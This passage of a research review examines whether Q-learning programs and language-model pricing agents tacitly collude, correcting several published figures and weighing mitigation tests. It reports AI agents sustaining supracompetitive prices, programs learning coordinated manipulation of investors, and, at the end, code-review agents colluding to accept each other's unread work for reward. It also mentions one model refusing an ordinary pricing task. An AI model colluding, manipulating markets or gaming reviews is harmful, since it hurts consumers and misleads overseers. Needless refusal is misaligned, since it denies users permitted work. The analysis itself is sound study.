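The last row is the most useful for separating the two claims, because only a threat of punishment should work better on more patient traders. Goldstein's 2026 paper *AI Trading in Financial Markets* charts profits against noise and shows collusive profits at low and high noise, but not in between. Intermediate noise may be strong enough to obscure the rival's orders but too weak to cause a lasting bias.

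Even in the low-noise markets, aggressive trading after a strong price move doesn't prove that every deviation is unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that similar reactions in the pricing game deterred single price cuts, but nearly all agents could still have profited from a longer plan of deviation.

Both routes make prices less accurate. In the example, the price moves two-thirds of the way to the asset's true value at the Nash equilibrium, but only halfway under full collusion. Dou and colleagues report that, under both routes, higher collusive profits go with lower liquidity, less informative prices and more mispricing. When liquidity is lower, an order of a given size moves the price further, which also affects other investors.

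### Is cautious trading collusion?

Dou and colleagues define collusion more loosely than Harrington does. They require only that traders earn more than the Nash profit and that each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by deviating. Over-pruning meets this definition, but they acknowledge that it may not count as collusion by Calvano and colleagues' standard.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" altogether. He counts 322 uses of it and its variants in the Wharton paper, although the paper's abstract denies any agreement, communication or intent. His objection is fair about ordinary usage and perhaps about the law, but the economic definition has never required an agreement. The price-trigger result can qualify as tacit collusion if the punishment deters deviations. In the over-pruning result, the traders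 hold back because they are mistaken about their own profits, so it does not qualify.

### Agents that plan ahead

The programs described so far learn from past outcomes. In a follow-up, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou and colleagues study programs that also anticipate how today's trades will affect later opportunities. Goldstein calls this method "coupled Q-learning", which is unrelated to Banchio and Mantegazza's coupling.

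The market now includes positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. It also has arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited capacity to correct it. When good news arrives, the planning programs buy aggressively together and push the price above the asset's value. The positive-feedback investors follow, and the programs then sell together at a profit. They can do the reverse after bad news.

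Goldstein reports that the programs learn this manipulation without communicating, and that ordinary Q-learning programs do not produce the same pattern. He likens the mechanism to price-trigger strategies, although sustaining it takes more than a simple trigger. Cautious trading does harm by making prices respond too little to news, while this manipulation makes them overreact and adds volatility.

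These results extend the second claim from keeping a price high to coordinating a sequence of trades. The coordination is also a little less spontaneous, because the designer gives the programs a structure for planning. Goldstein argues that simulations with AI agents avoid a common weakness of laboratory experiments, because the agents have no information about whether they are in a simulation or a real market. But a program can behave identically in both only if it meets the same conditions in both, and the simulated market may be a poor model of the real one, with different rivals, investors or noise.

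### Does faster trading solve the time problem?

Training could take a shop decades, but Calvano and colleagues suggested that it might be much shorter in financial markets. Han argues that high-frequency trading could let dealers learn to collude much faster than online retailers.

The argument has some force for market makers. If one client arrives every second, 20,000 clients take less than one US trading day of six and a half hours, and a million take about 43 trading days. Colliard and colleagues' dealers also value all profits equally, so the objection that a firm hardly cares about profits after training doesn't apply to them. But they learn the asset's payoff after every client. A real dealer may have to wait to find out whether a trade was profitable, and if so it learns more slowly than it trades.

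Speed helps much less in the model of informed traders, because each period ends when an asset expires and everyone learns its value. Dou and colleagues give options and futures close to expiry as examples, and these don't expire a thousand times a second. At that rate, 20 million periods would take under six hours, and 50 billion would take about eight and a half years of trading. With one expiry per trading day, even 20 million periods would take about 79,000 years.

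The discount factor is a related problem. Dou and colleagues describe δ = 0.95 as a relatively high value that reflects high-frequency trading. But if a period lasts a fraction of a second, this value means that traders discount profits by 5 percent in that time. Den Boer and colleagues' horizon objection therefore applies here too. A realistic δ would be much closer to 1, where collusion disappeared in the two-price game.

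Dou and colleagues respond that firms don't train such programs in live markets. They report that hedge funds often use simulated markets to train programs that execute trades. Simulation removes most of the waiting but, as in the pricing game, programs trained separately may not coordinate.

### Which criticisms carry over

The criticism of exploration applies most directly to the market makers, whose prices stay high because they stop experimenting too soon. When Colliard and colleagues kept the exploration rate above a minimum level, prices became much more competitive. But moderate increases in exploration were not enough. Spreads were well above the competitive level in all nine combinations of learning rate and exploration speed they tested. When exploration declined most slowly, the market makers would have tried each price about 1,400 times through random choices alone. Calvano and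 colleagues' memoryless programs learned to compete with far fewer tries, but they had only 15 prices to choose from and no noise from customers or asset values.

Starting values could also matter. Colliard and colleagues set them between 3 and 6, although even a monopolist would earn only about 0.70 per client. Calvano and colleagues blame such high values for spurious collusion. The starting values are unlikely to explain all of the result, because spreads also stayed high with a learning rate of 0.1, at which a starting value loses nearly all its weight after 90 tries. Dou and colleagues report that different starting values made little difference for the informed traders.

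Dou and colleagues also varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration declines, and found higher profits over a broad range. They calculate that random exploration tries each order size about 1.3 million times, but that is the total across all 3,100 states. The table has 46,500 entries, so the average is about 430 tries per entry, close to the most extensive exploration in the 2020 pricing study.

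The informed traders' high profits are weak evidence of learning because of the orders the programs could choose from. Dou and colleagues built the list of orders around the collusive and Nash orders, in the same way as the baseline price list. Even two programs that choose at random from this list have a Δ of about 0.68 in the baseline market. The case for price-trigger collusion therefore depends on how the programs react to prices.

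The prices available to the market makers are also mostly above the competitive price of 2.8, with 121 of the 139 exceeding it. Against a rival that chooses at random, the most profitable price is about 5.6, only six steps above the average final price. A different range of prices would probably change where undercutting begins, and perhaps where it ends. The spacing between prices is less arbitrary than in the pricing game, because an exchange or regulator sets the tick size.

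Identical agents are still a concern, although both groups tried unequal settings. Dou and colleagues included traders with different learning rates. Colliard and colleagues gave two dealers nine possible settings each and examined all 81 combinations. Five were stable, meaning that neither dealer had a statistically clear reason to switch settings, and two of those five had unequal exploration speeds.

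These tests also weaken the argument that a firm would choose a better algorithm. A dealer that learns to undercut gains customers at first, but its rival then earns nothing, tries other prices and eventually lowers its price too. Over 1,000 simulations, no change of settings clearly raised a dealer's total profit. Colliard and colleagues add that even a fully rational dealer would have no incentive to keep undercutting a Q-learning rival, because the resulting price cuts would destroy its own profit.

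*Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (2026) provides a broader test than changing the settings of Q-learning, because it changes the algorithm. It uses dealers with no swap regret, since this stricter learning standard, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied, rules out some collusive outcomes. The ordinary Q-learning dealers don't meet the standard, because each could have earned nearly twice as much by quoting 4.9 whenever it quoted 5.

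## Language models as pricing agents

An LLM pricing agent is a large language model that receives market data as text and replies with a price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing. Their experiments, which they extended until 2026, are the starting point for most later work on these agents.

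### How a language model sets a price

In each period, the agent receives a prompt that states its goal, the unit cost and the most that any customer would pay. The prompt also lists both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods. The model has no memory between periods, so it keeps two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights. It writes out its reasoning, rewrites both files and sets a price.

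In one example from Fish and colleagues, both firms charged 1.80 in period 9, and the agent sold 40.83 units for a profit of 32.66. (Sales and profits are 100 times larger than in the baseline market, to give the model more natural numbers.) The agent wrote in its notes that pricing a little below the competitor had earned the most, and it planned to continue doing so.

A Q-learning program needs hundreds of thousands of periods of training, but a language model can set a sensible price in the first period. The experiments by Fish and colleagues last 300 periods, which is under two weeks at one price change an hour, so the objection about training time largely no longer applies.

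The model also starts with knowledge that a Q-learning program lacks. Its training text probably includes economics textbooks and accounts of price wars and court cases. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that research on collusion, including papers like their own, influences how models price. The model itself stays fixed during the experiment, while its notes and the market data it receives change. Q-learning programs that punish price cuts must have learned to do so by trial and error, but a language model may be applying something from its training text. "Spontaneous" here therefore means only that nobody asked the model for high prices.

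### The experiment with GPT-4

Fish and colleagues first checked whether models could price well without a competitor. They gave five models three runs of 300 periods each as a monopolist. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three runs and, after the first 100 periods, earned at least 99 percent of the maximum profit in 96 percent of periods. GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 never settled at that price, and Claude 2.1 twice refused to continue, once because its advice might "manipulate prices". In a further test, GPT-4 did better when it kept its notes, reaching the monopoly price in 12 of 12 runs, compared with 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period.

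They then placed two GPT-4 agents in the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues, where the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. They multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers. They tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. Each run lasted 300 periods, and they averaged prices over the last 50.

Prices were supracompetitive with both versions. With the first, they were significantly higher than with the second and sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level. With the second, prices averaged 1.689, which gives a collusion index (CI) of about 0.48, and the profit gain Δ was about 0.55. Prices were also high when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product.

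Fish and colleagues call this algorithmic collusion, but they define it broadly as any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. The price results alone don't show whether the agents deter price cuts.

### What the instructions asked for

Both versions of the instructions begin in the same way. They describe the task, say that the top priority is to maximise profit in the long run and encourage the agent to explore different strategies. They differ in what follows:

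- The profit wording adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The sales wording allows risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each wording whether undercutting usually increases sales, all 20 answers from each group were yes, so the sales wording doesn't give the model new information. It seems to change which considerations the agent acts on. Agents with the profit wording more often planned to stay within a profitable price range, while those with the sales wording more often planned to undercut the competitor.

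Wording had an even larger effect in auctions where two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, agents often bid well below the item's value and earned an average of 11.5 percent of that value. When the instructions mentioned instead that higher bids win more often, agents bid close to the full value and earned 0.6 percent.

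These instructions are consistent with the claim that nobody told the pricing agents to collude. Neither wording mentions cooperation, retaliation, price wars or the fact that the competitor is a program. The agents' goal of maximising long-run profit is also the goal of Q-learning programs.

But the instructions aren't neutral. An agent told to avoid anything that undermines profitability has a reason to stop experimenting once it earns a good profit, and too little experimentation can keep prices high without any threat of punishment. The stated limit on what customers would pay may also push prices up. Fish and colleagues set it at 2.34 times the monopoly price, or about 4.51. In one of their two published examples, the competitor opened at 2.76, halfway between the unit cost and the limit, and in the other it opened at 3.75. An agent that starts so high and gradually lowers its price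 could stop before it reaches the Nash price. Repeating the experiment with a lower limit would test this.

Those two examples also use a third wording, which tells the agent to pay careful attention to the competitor's prices and respond in the way that maximises profit. This comes closer to suggesting a strategy, but it was not used to produce the main results.

A seller would struggle to spot any of this in advance. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

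### Do other models price the same way?

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-wording experiment with GPT-5.2, again with 21 runs. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, well above the Nash price. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 at the Nash price and 33.75 at the monopoly price, which gives a Δ of 0.43. This is below the CI of 0.70, which means that some pairs charged unequal prices or priced outside the range between the Nash and monopoly prices.

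The wording shifted DeepSeek-V3.1's prices in the same direction, but its prices were lower. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the original instructions for 21 runs with each wording. With the profit wording, 76 percent of runs ended above the Nash price and about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the sales wording, 29 percent ended above the Nash price, and the average price was below it.

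The widest comparison, Lee and Park's *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), covers nine models. Lee and Park ran markets of two and three sellers for 300 periods, and every seller in a market used the same model. The agents received less information, only the previous period's prices and their own cumulative profit. They were also instructed to think carefully about how today's price affects future outcomes, which is closer to a hint about competitors' reactions than anything in the two main prompt wordings used by Fish and colleagues.

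Lee and Park's figures for two sellers need correcting. They calculated Δ from a Nash profit of 0.183 and a monopoly profit of 0.316, but the correct values for the market they describe are 0.2229 and 0.3375. That is why some of their periods have a Δ of up to 1.161, when 1 should be the maximum. The benchmarks for three sellers are nearly right. Recalculating the two-seller figures changes the comparison:

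| Model | Two sellers, as published | Two sellers, recalculated | Three sellers, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.10 |

Lee and Park conclude that a third seller reduced collusion in all three proprietary models, GPT-5 and the two Claude models, but with the correct benchmarks, collusion clearly fell only for Sonnet 4.5. The three-seller averages come from six runs per model and vary widely. In one representative run, Sonnet 4.5 agents came close to the monopoly price within 20 periods and stayed there, while GPT-5 agents had a price war and then recovered to above the Nash price.

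The other five models, all open-weight, earned less than the Nash profit, and Llama-3.1 8B agents often priced below cost. This isn't good evidence that these models compete, because the published instructions don't state the unit cost. An agent had to work it out from changes in its cumulative profit, which the smaller models may have been unable to do. Lee and Park also found that a model's stated reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it is keeping prices high.

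Price levels and model rankings are the results most likely to become outdated. The main experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and later models already price differently under the same instructions. The finding that weak models set low prices will probably not last either, since those prices seem to reflect poor pricing skills. The effect of wording has lasted better, appearing in GPT-4 and again in DeepSeek-V3.1, although Lee and Park found no statistically significant effect for the proprietary models when there were three sellers.

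### What the agents can see

A firm also has to decide what data the model receives and how often it sets a price. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied both, mostly with Gemini 3 Flash.

Their main market is one in which competition should be fierce. Two firms sell identical products, each unit costs 0.10, customers will pay up to 0.36, and the cheaper firm makes every sale. The Nash prices on the researchers' price list are 0.126 or lower. They compared two ways of using the model:

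- In the first, the model set a price every period from the full record of the last 100 periods, including the competitor's prices. In five runs of 300 periods, customers kept only 15 percent of the possible gains from trade, which implies an average price of about 0.32.
- In the second, the model saw a summary of its own results and not the competitor's prices. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigned a probability to each of 21 prices, and a program drew prices at random from this distribution. In ten runs of 2,000 periods for each interval, customers kept 95 percent of the gains, which implies a price of about 0.11.

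Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in the baseline market with differentiated products, with five runs for each change. With full records and visible competitor prices, the CI was about 1. Having the model choose from a list or assign probabilities made little difference. Hiding the competitor's price roughly halved the CI, as did replacing the record with a summary. Combining the summary, the hidden price, the probabilities and a 50-period interval lowered the CI to 0.13.

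The same model can therefore price near the monopoly level or close to the Nash level, depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Individual runs varied widely, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The general result may also hold for models newer than Gemini 3 Flash, because they too can't respond directly to a price they aren't shown. In single runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, where both agents could see prices, those prices also ended well above cost.

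A firm could profit from the cheaper arrangement, in which the model updates only every 25 periods. Over 2,000 periods against four standard learning algorithms, a firm using it earned 71 to 72 percent of the two firms' combined profit, mostly by undercutting opponents that were still learning. The first firm to adopt a language model might therefore lower prices.

### Is the threat of a price war keeping prices high?

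Fish and colleagues looked for a collusive strategy in the agents' notes. They split GPT-4's plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. By their measure of meaning, 221 of these were about avoiding one. About 60 percent of those 221 sentences came from agents with the profit wording. Explicit concern about price wars therefore appeared in only about one sentence in 400.

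To test whether such sentences affect prices, they went back to periods 2 to 13 of each run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and asked for a new price. Over 3,024 tests, the price rose by an average of 0.039, or about 9 percent of the gap between the Nash and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038, so erasing the insights cannot explain both results.

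This is good evidence that the agents act on their notes, but weaker evidence that the expectation of retaliation keeps prices high, because the inserted sentences also contained pricing advice. One included advice to avoid "drastic drops in our price", and another included advice to avoid constantly undercutting the competitor. A better test would be to insert a warning of retaliation without any pricing advice.

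Fish and colleagues also measured how agents responded to each other after period 100. With the profit wording, an agent's next price was about 0.010 lower when its competitor's last price was 0.10 lower, and about half of each change in an agent's own price carried over to the next period. With the sales wording, the agent's next price was only 0.002 lower for the same difference in the competitor's price. They consider this pattern consistent with rewards and punishments, which were stronger where prices were higher.

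But a response of this size would not deter a price cut. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.70 for a single period. It gains about 0.028 in the units of the baseline market. The competitor's price then falls by 0.010, by 0.005 in the next period and by less after that, which costs the first firm about 0.011 in total. A permanent cut would also be profitable, because the competitor would eventually match only a fifth of it. These figures come from average responses to ordinary price changes, and an agent might react more sharply to a large cut. Fish and colleagues could have tested this by forcing one agent to undercut, as researchers have done with Q-learning programs, but neither of their analyses does this.

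Garra's estimates imply that DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, by contrast, would eventually match about 95 percent of a permanent price cut, although small errors in the estimates would change that figure considerably. Matching this much of a cut could deter undercutting, but the figure is about the same for both wordings, and with the sales wording prices ended below the Nash level on average. The immediate response was also larger with the sales wording, the reverse of what Fish and colleagues found. Agents that follow each other's prices can evidently end up at low prices as easily as at high ones.

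Other results also suggest that punishment may not be necessary. When Fish and colleagues told agents with the sales wording to prefer earlier profit to later, the average price barely changed, although less patient firms should be harder to deter from undercutting. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, two Gemini agents with different interfaces could see each other's prices. One charged the maximum of 0.36 throughout the last 100 periods. The other undercut it by one step in about a third of those periods, won every sale when it did, and earned 66 percent of the combined profit. The first agent never retaliated. In another run, an agent lost most of the profit to a learning algorithm that undercut it, and abandoned its high price only after about 200 periods.

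These were single runs against opponents that were not copies of the agent, but they show that a language model can keep its price high while a competitor profits from undercutting it. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" and don't claim that the high prices are an equilibrium.

### Attempts to bring prices down

Garra tested three ways of lowering prices in markets with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The first added a warning to the instructions that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from a firm's profit when prices stayed above the Nash level. The third added a seller that drew a random price between about 1.43 and 1.52 each period. Each figure is an average over seven runs:

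| Measure | Price, profit wording | CI, profit wording | Price, sales wording | CI, sales wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Random seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

With the warning, six of the seven runs with the profit wording still ended above the Nash price. The damages worked better, even though the agents didn't know about them and saw only a lower profit. At Garra's settings, two firms that kept charging the monopoly price would each earn about 33.8 per period and lose about 16.3 in damages. That leaves 17.5, less than the 22.3 they would earn at the Nash price. Because the damages made high prices less profitable than the Nash price, the agents could respond without giving up a collusive strategy.

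The random seller lowers the Nash price to about 1.39, and Garra calculated the CI for that row from the new benchmarks. The agents priced even lower, so they were passing up profit. If their pricing errors can push prices below the Nash level, errors in the other direction may explain some of the high prices elsewhere.

### Dividing the market

Firms that sell several products can also avoid competition by each keeping to its own product. Suppose two firms can make two products, each with the same demand and cost as in Waltman and Kaymak's market. If both firms make both products at the Nash level, each earns 144 per product, or 288 in total. If each is instead the sole supplier of one product, each earns 324. Either firm could then gain another 81 by also producing 9 units of its rival's product, if the rival did not react.

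Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) reported in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that language models divide markets in this way. The models choose quantities of several products over repeated periods. They keep notes but cannot communicate. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used the same setting in *Institutional AI* to test ways of preventing market division. They studied three pairings of identical models and three of different models, and ran 90 simulations under each set of rules. They graded each run by how far the firms had specialised and how concentrated the markets had become.

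Without intervention, half of the runs showed severe collusion by this measure. Banning collusion in the instructions did not reliably help. The researchers then added public rules with penalties, and software that checked the market results for evidence of coordination and applied the penalties. The share of runs with severe collusion fell to 5.6 percent, and the average grade fell from 3.1 to 1.8.

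These grades measure how the firms divided production, not why neither entered the other's market. A firm may stay out because it expects retaliation, or because its notes list its current product as profitable and it never tries the other one. To tell which, researchers would have to force one firm into its rival's market and measure whether entry is profitable.

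## Markets of mixed language models and altered conditions

Most experiments with language models gave every firm the same model, instructions and data. Real competitors would probably differ in all three. Two studies have varied these conditions, and they seem to disagree. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that collusion often weakens when the agents differ. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) finds that mixing models does not reduce collusion by itself.

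### Changing one condition at a time

Keppo and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, in the baseline market of Calvano and colleagues. Each agent sees up to 100 past periods of prices, sales and profits. Its instructions give the unit cost and the discount factor δ, but not the demand formula. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 periods per run, and stopped a run early once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods in a row.

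They treat this as the sign of sustained collusion, but it shows only that prices are similar, not that they are high. Two agents with δ = 0, who care only about immediate profit, also met the criterion, at the Nash price. Two patient agents, with δ = 0.95, met it after 195 periods on average. That count includes the 100 periods of similar prices, so their prices had come together after about 95. The last column converts the average prices to the collusion index (CI):

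| Sellers | Periods to convergence | Price | CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 195 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| Two short-sighted agents | 159 | 1.47 | 0.00 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | 151 | 1.58 | 0.23 |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 458 | 1.78 | 0.67 |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learner | never | 1.51 | 0.07 |
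| Patient agent and Q-learner that keeps learning | never | 1.58 | 0.24 |

Unequal patience cut the price increase over the Nash level from 22 to 10 percent, and unequal information cut it to 7 percent, so prices stayed supracompetitive in both cases.

Punishment does not easily explain the remaining increase. No threat can deter a short-sighted agent (δ = 0), so in theory a pair that includes one should end at the Nash price. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. The demand formula implies that they earned roughly 0.264 and 0.298 per period. The short-sighted agent could have earned only about 1 percent more by charging its most profitable price, 1.55. The patient agent kept its price high, and the short-sighted agent profited by undercutting it.

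For unequal information, Keppo and colleagues extend the grim-trigger calculation. Suppose a firm notices its rival's price cut with probability ρ. With the profits from the two-price game, the rival has no reason to cut if

δ ≥ 0.0304 / (0.0304 + 0.1146ρ)

When detection is certain, this gives the familiar threshold of 0.21. At ρ = 0.1 the threshold is 0.73, and at δ = 0.95 even a 1.4 percent chance of detection is enough to sustain collusion. The theory therefore predicts that collusion breaks down only when a firm can barely observe its rival's prices.

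One agent in the experiment was close to that, since it saw only its own results. In the run the paper describes, it kept its price at 1.60. The informed agent tried a higher price, got no response and settled at 1.55, close to the most profitable reply. The uninformed agent could have earned about 3 percent more at 1.51 but never discovered this. Bichler and colleagues also found much lower prices when they hid the competitor's price.

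The two models of different sizes kept prices high, though they took more than twice as long to converge. Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader because it held its price steady while the smaller one tried different prices. But in their example the leader ended up charging 1.75 and the follower 1.80, and the leader earned the higher profit, about 0.343 against 0.300.

### Q-learners as rivals

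Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learners against each other, then paired each one with a language model, either freezing the Q-learner or letting it continue learning. No pair met the convergence criterion within 1,000 periods. The researchers argue that Q-learners can't interpret a language model's attempts to cooperate through its prices.

The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. Trained Q-learners also lose most of their coordination when they meet Q-learners from different sessions. The Q-learners here may also have learned little during their initial training. The published exploration schedule, exp(−0.004t), produces only about 250 random choices in total, which is far too few for a table with thousands of entries if the same schedule applied to that training.

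The criterion is also a poor measure of competition in these pairs, because a Q-learner that jumps between listed prices can fail it at any price level. For runs that never converged, the published price is the lower of the two prices in the final period, so the CI values in the last two rows of the table are probably too low.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that collusion weakens with four patient agents and fails to emerge with five. Their price increases for these larger markets need correcting, because they measured them all against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as sellers enter:

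| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Increase, as published | Increase, corrected | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22 percent | 22 percent | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36 percent | 46 percent | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11 percent | 23 percent | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3 percent | 15 percent | 0.26 |

Three agents charged the monopoly price on average. With five agents, even the lowest price in the final period, 1.51, was at least 15 percent above the Nash level, although prices look almost competitive in the published figures. The five agents failed to converge partly because every pair of sellers has to stay within 5 percent, and five sellers form ten pairs. Adding sellers did slow the agents down, and a fourth and fifth brought prices closer to the Nash level but not down to it.

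### A second model, with different results

Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-seller experiments with GPT-5-mini, running each condition five times. Two patient agents charged 2.31. The price fell to 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.09 when only one could see its rival's prices. The researchers conclude that differences between agents again weakened collusion.

But all three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.93, so the fall in price raised the firms' profits. Two firms that charge 2.31 earn about 0.239 each, a profit gain Δ of 0.14, while two that charge 2.00 earn about 0.333 each, a Δ of 0.96. Measured by profit, unequal patience made these markets far more collusive.

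The two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged only 1.05, though either could have earned more than three times as much in the same period by charging about 1.33. Telling this model to ignore the future evidently did more than remove the threat of retaliation, so its response to δ is weak evidence that this threat had kept prices high.

An instruction to avoid collusion also lowered the price set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents to 1.04, barely above cost. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had found that a similar ban did not work reliably with other models. A firm would have little reason to use an instruction that removes nearly all its profit.

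### Four models in one market

Lee kept the instructions and data the same and changed only the models. The four sellers in each market used inexpensive models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee set each model's reasoning to the lowest available level. Agents saw the last 20 periods and kept two short notes. Their instructions were a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit wording.

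Lee tested eleven compositions, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. All sellers used the same model in four compositions, two sellers used one model and two used another in six, and each seller used a different model in the last. The results are averages over the last 50 periods, and a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods. The Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

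| Models in the market | Average price | Profit gain Δ | Settled runs, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
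| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

Prices and profits stayed high in markets with only Claude or only Gemini agents. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the Nash price. The GPT markets had a negative Δ because most drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying. Prices were also too high in four of the Gemini runs, which stayed at 3.00, the price that every Gemini agent charged in the first period. At 3.00 a firm earns less than half the Nash profit.

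These opening prices may come from the instructions, in which Lee told the agents that prices had to be between 0 and 5. Gemini's 3.00 is halfway between the unit cost of 1 and the maximum price, and Claude always opened at 2.50, half the maximum. A lower maximum might therefore have produced lower prices, as it might have in the experiments by Fish and colleagues.

### What mixing does

Δ averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across markets with a single model, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of mixing seemed to depend on which models were present. Two Gemini sellers and two DeepSeek sellers together produced a Δ of 0.73, well above the 0.48 average of their single-model results. Claude and DeepSeek together reached 0.33, below their average of 0.52. With one seller of each model, half the runs ended near the Nash price.

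Lee's explanation is that Gemini starts with a high price and soon stops lowering it. Gemini and Claude made most of their price changes in the first 30 periods and then almost stopped, so prices tended to stay near the level they had reached by then. GPT kept adjusting its price, which prevented its rivals from settling. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

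The evidence is strong for GPT's effect on stability but tentative for Gemini's effect on profits. None of the seven differences between mixed and single-model markets remains statistically significant on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, although the fall in the market with all four models passes a second test.

### Who earns the profit

The models that kept prices high did not earn the most. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek sold more, so its profit was higher than Gemini's by 28 percent of the gap between the Nash and monopoly levels. In the two-and-two markets, DeepSeek earned more than any partner, Claude earned more than Gemini, and GPT earned least. Lee reports the same order when all four models compete, except that Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

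Lee compares this with price leadership, in which one firm sets a high price and the others profit by charging a little less. The arrangement lasted because the leader rarely retaliated. After period 30, Gemini lowered its price following only 22 percent of new undercuts, and Claude following 18 percent. Undercutting could bring large gains, since a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while three rivals charge 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34.

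High prices in these markets therefore seem to depend more on agents that stop experimenting than on the threat of punishment. Lee didn't force any large price cuts, though, and counted a difference of one cent as an undercut. Agents might respond more often to larger cuts.

The agents' notes don't support the punishment explanation either. DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53 percent of its notes and Claude in 4 percent, yet markets of Claude agents were far more profitable. Fish and colleagues had suggested that concern about price wars helps keep prices high, but across Lee's models, frequent mentions of price wars were not associated with higher profits. However, a model's notes may not reveal why it chose a price.

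### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies use different baselines for their mixed markets. Keppo and colleagues began with two agents that charged 1.80 and asked how much each change lowered that price. Lee compared each mixed market with the average of its models' separate results, which included the weak DeepSeek and GPT markets. A partner that keeps prices high could therefore raise the average.

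Keppo and colleagues mostly changed what an agent was trying to achieve or what it could see, both of which Lee held constant. Their closest test to Lee's paired a larger and a smaller language model with the same instructions. Like Lee, they found that high prices survived.

The number of sellers may matter less for some models than for others. Four DeepSeek agents had a CI of 0.42 in Keppo and colleagues' study and 0.24 in Lee's. But Lee's Claude markets, also with four sellers, had a CI of 0.80, and prices in the Gemini markets averaged above the monopoly price. DeepSeek agents' difficulty colluding in four-seller markets therefore doesn't generalize to all language models.

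Keppo and colleagues ended a run after 100 periods of similar prices, which limits what their study can show about persistence. They could not see whether a later price cut would have spread. Lee ran every market for 200 periods because a pilot had shown that stopping early would miss late changes. In that pilot, results after 300 periods were almost identical to those after 200.

### Replacing a partner

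Neither study replaced an agent partway through a run. Cahyono (2026) did so in *Sticky Collusion*, but in a task unrelated to pricing. Two agents look for bugs in code and then judge each other's work. They are allowed to accept that work only after reading its complete record, which is too long to send. A reward favours accepting anyway, and Cahyono calls it collusion when both agents do so.

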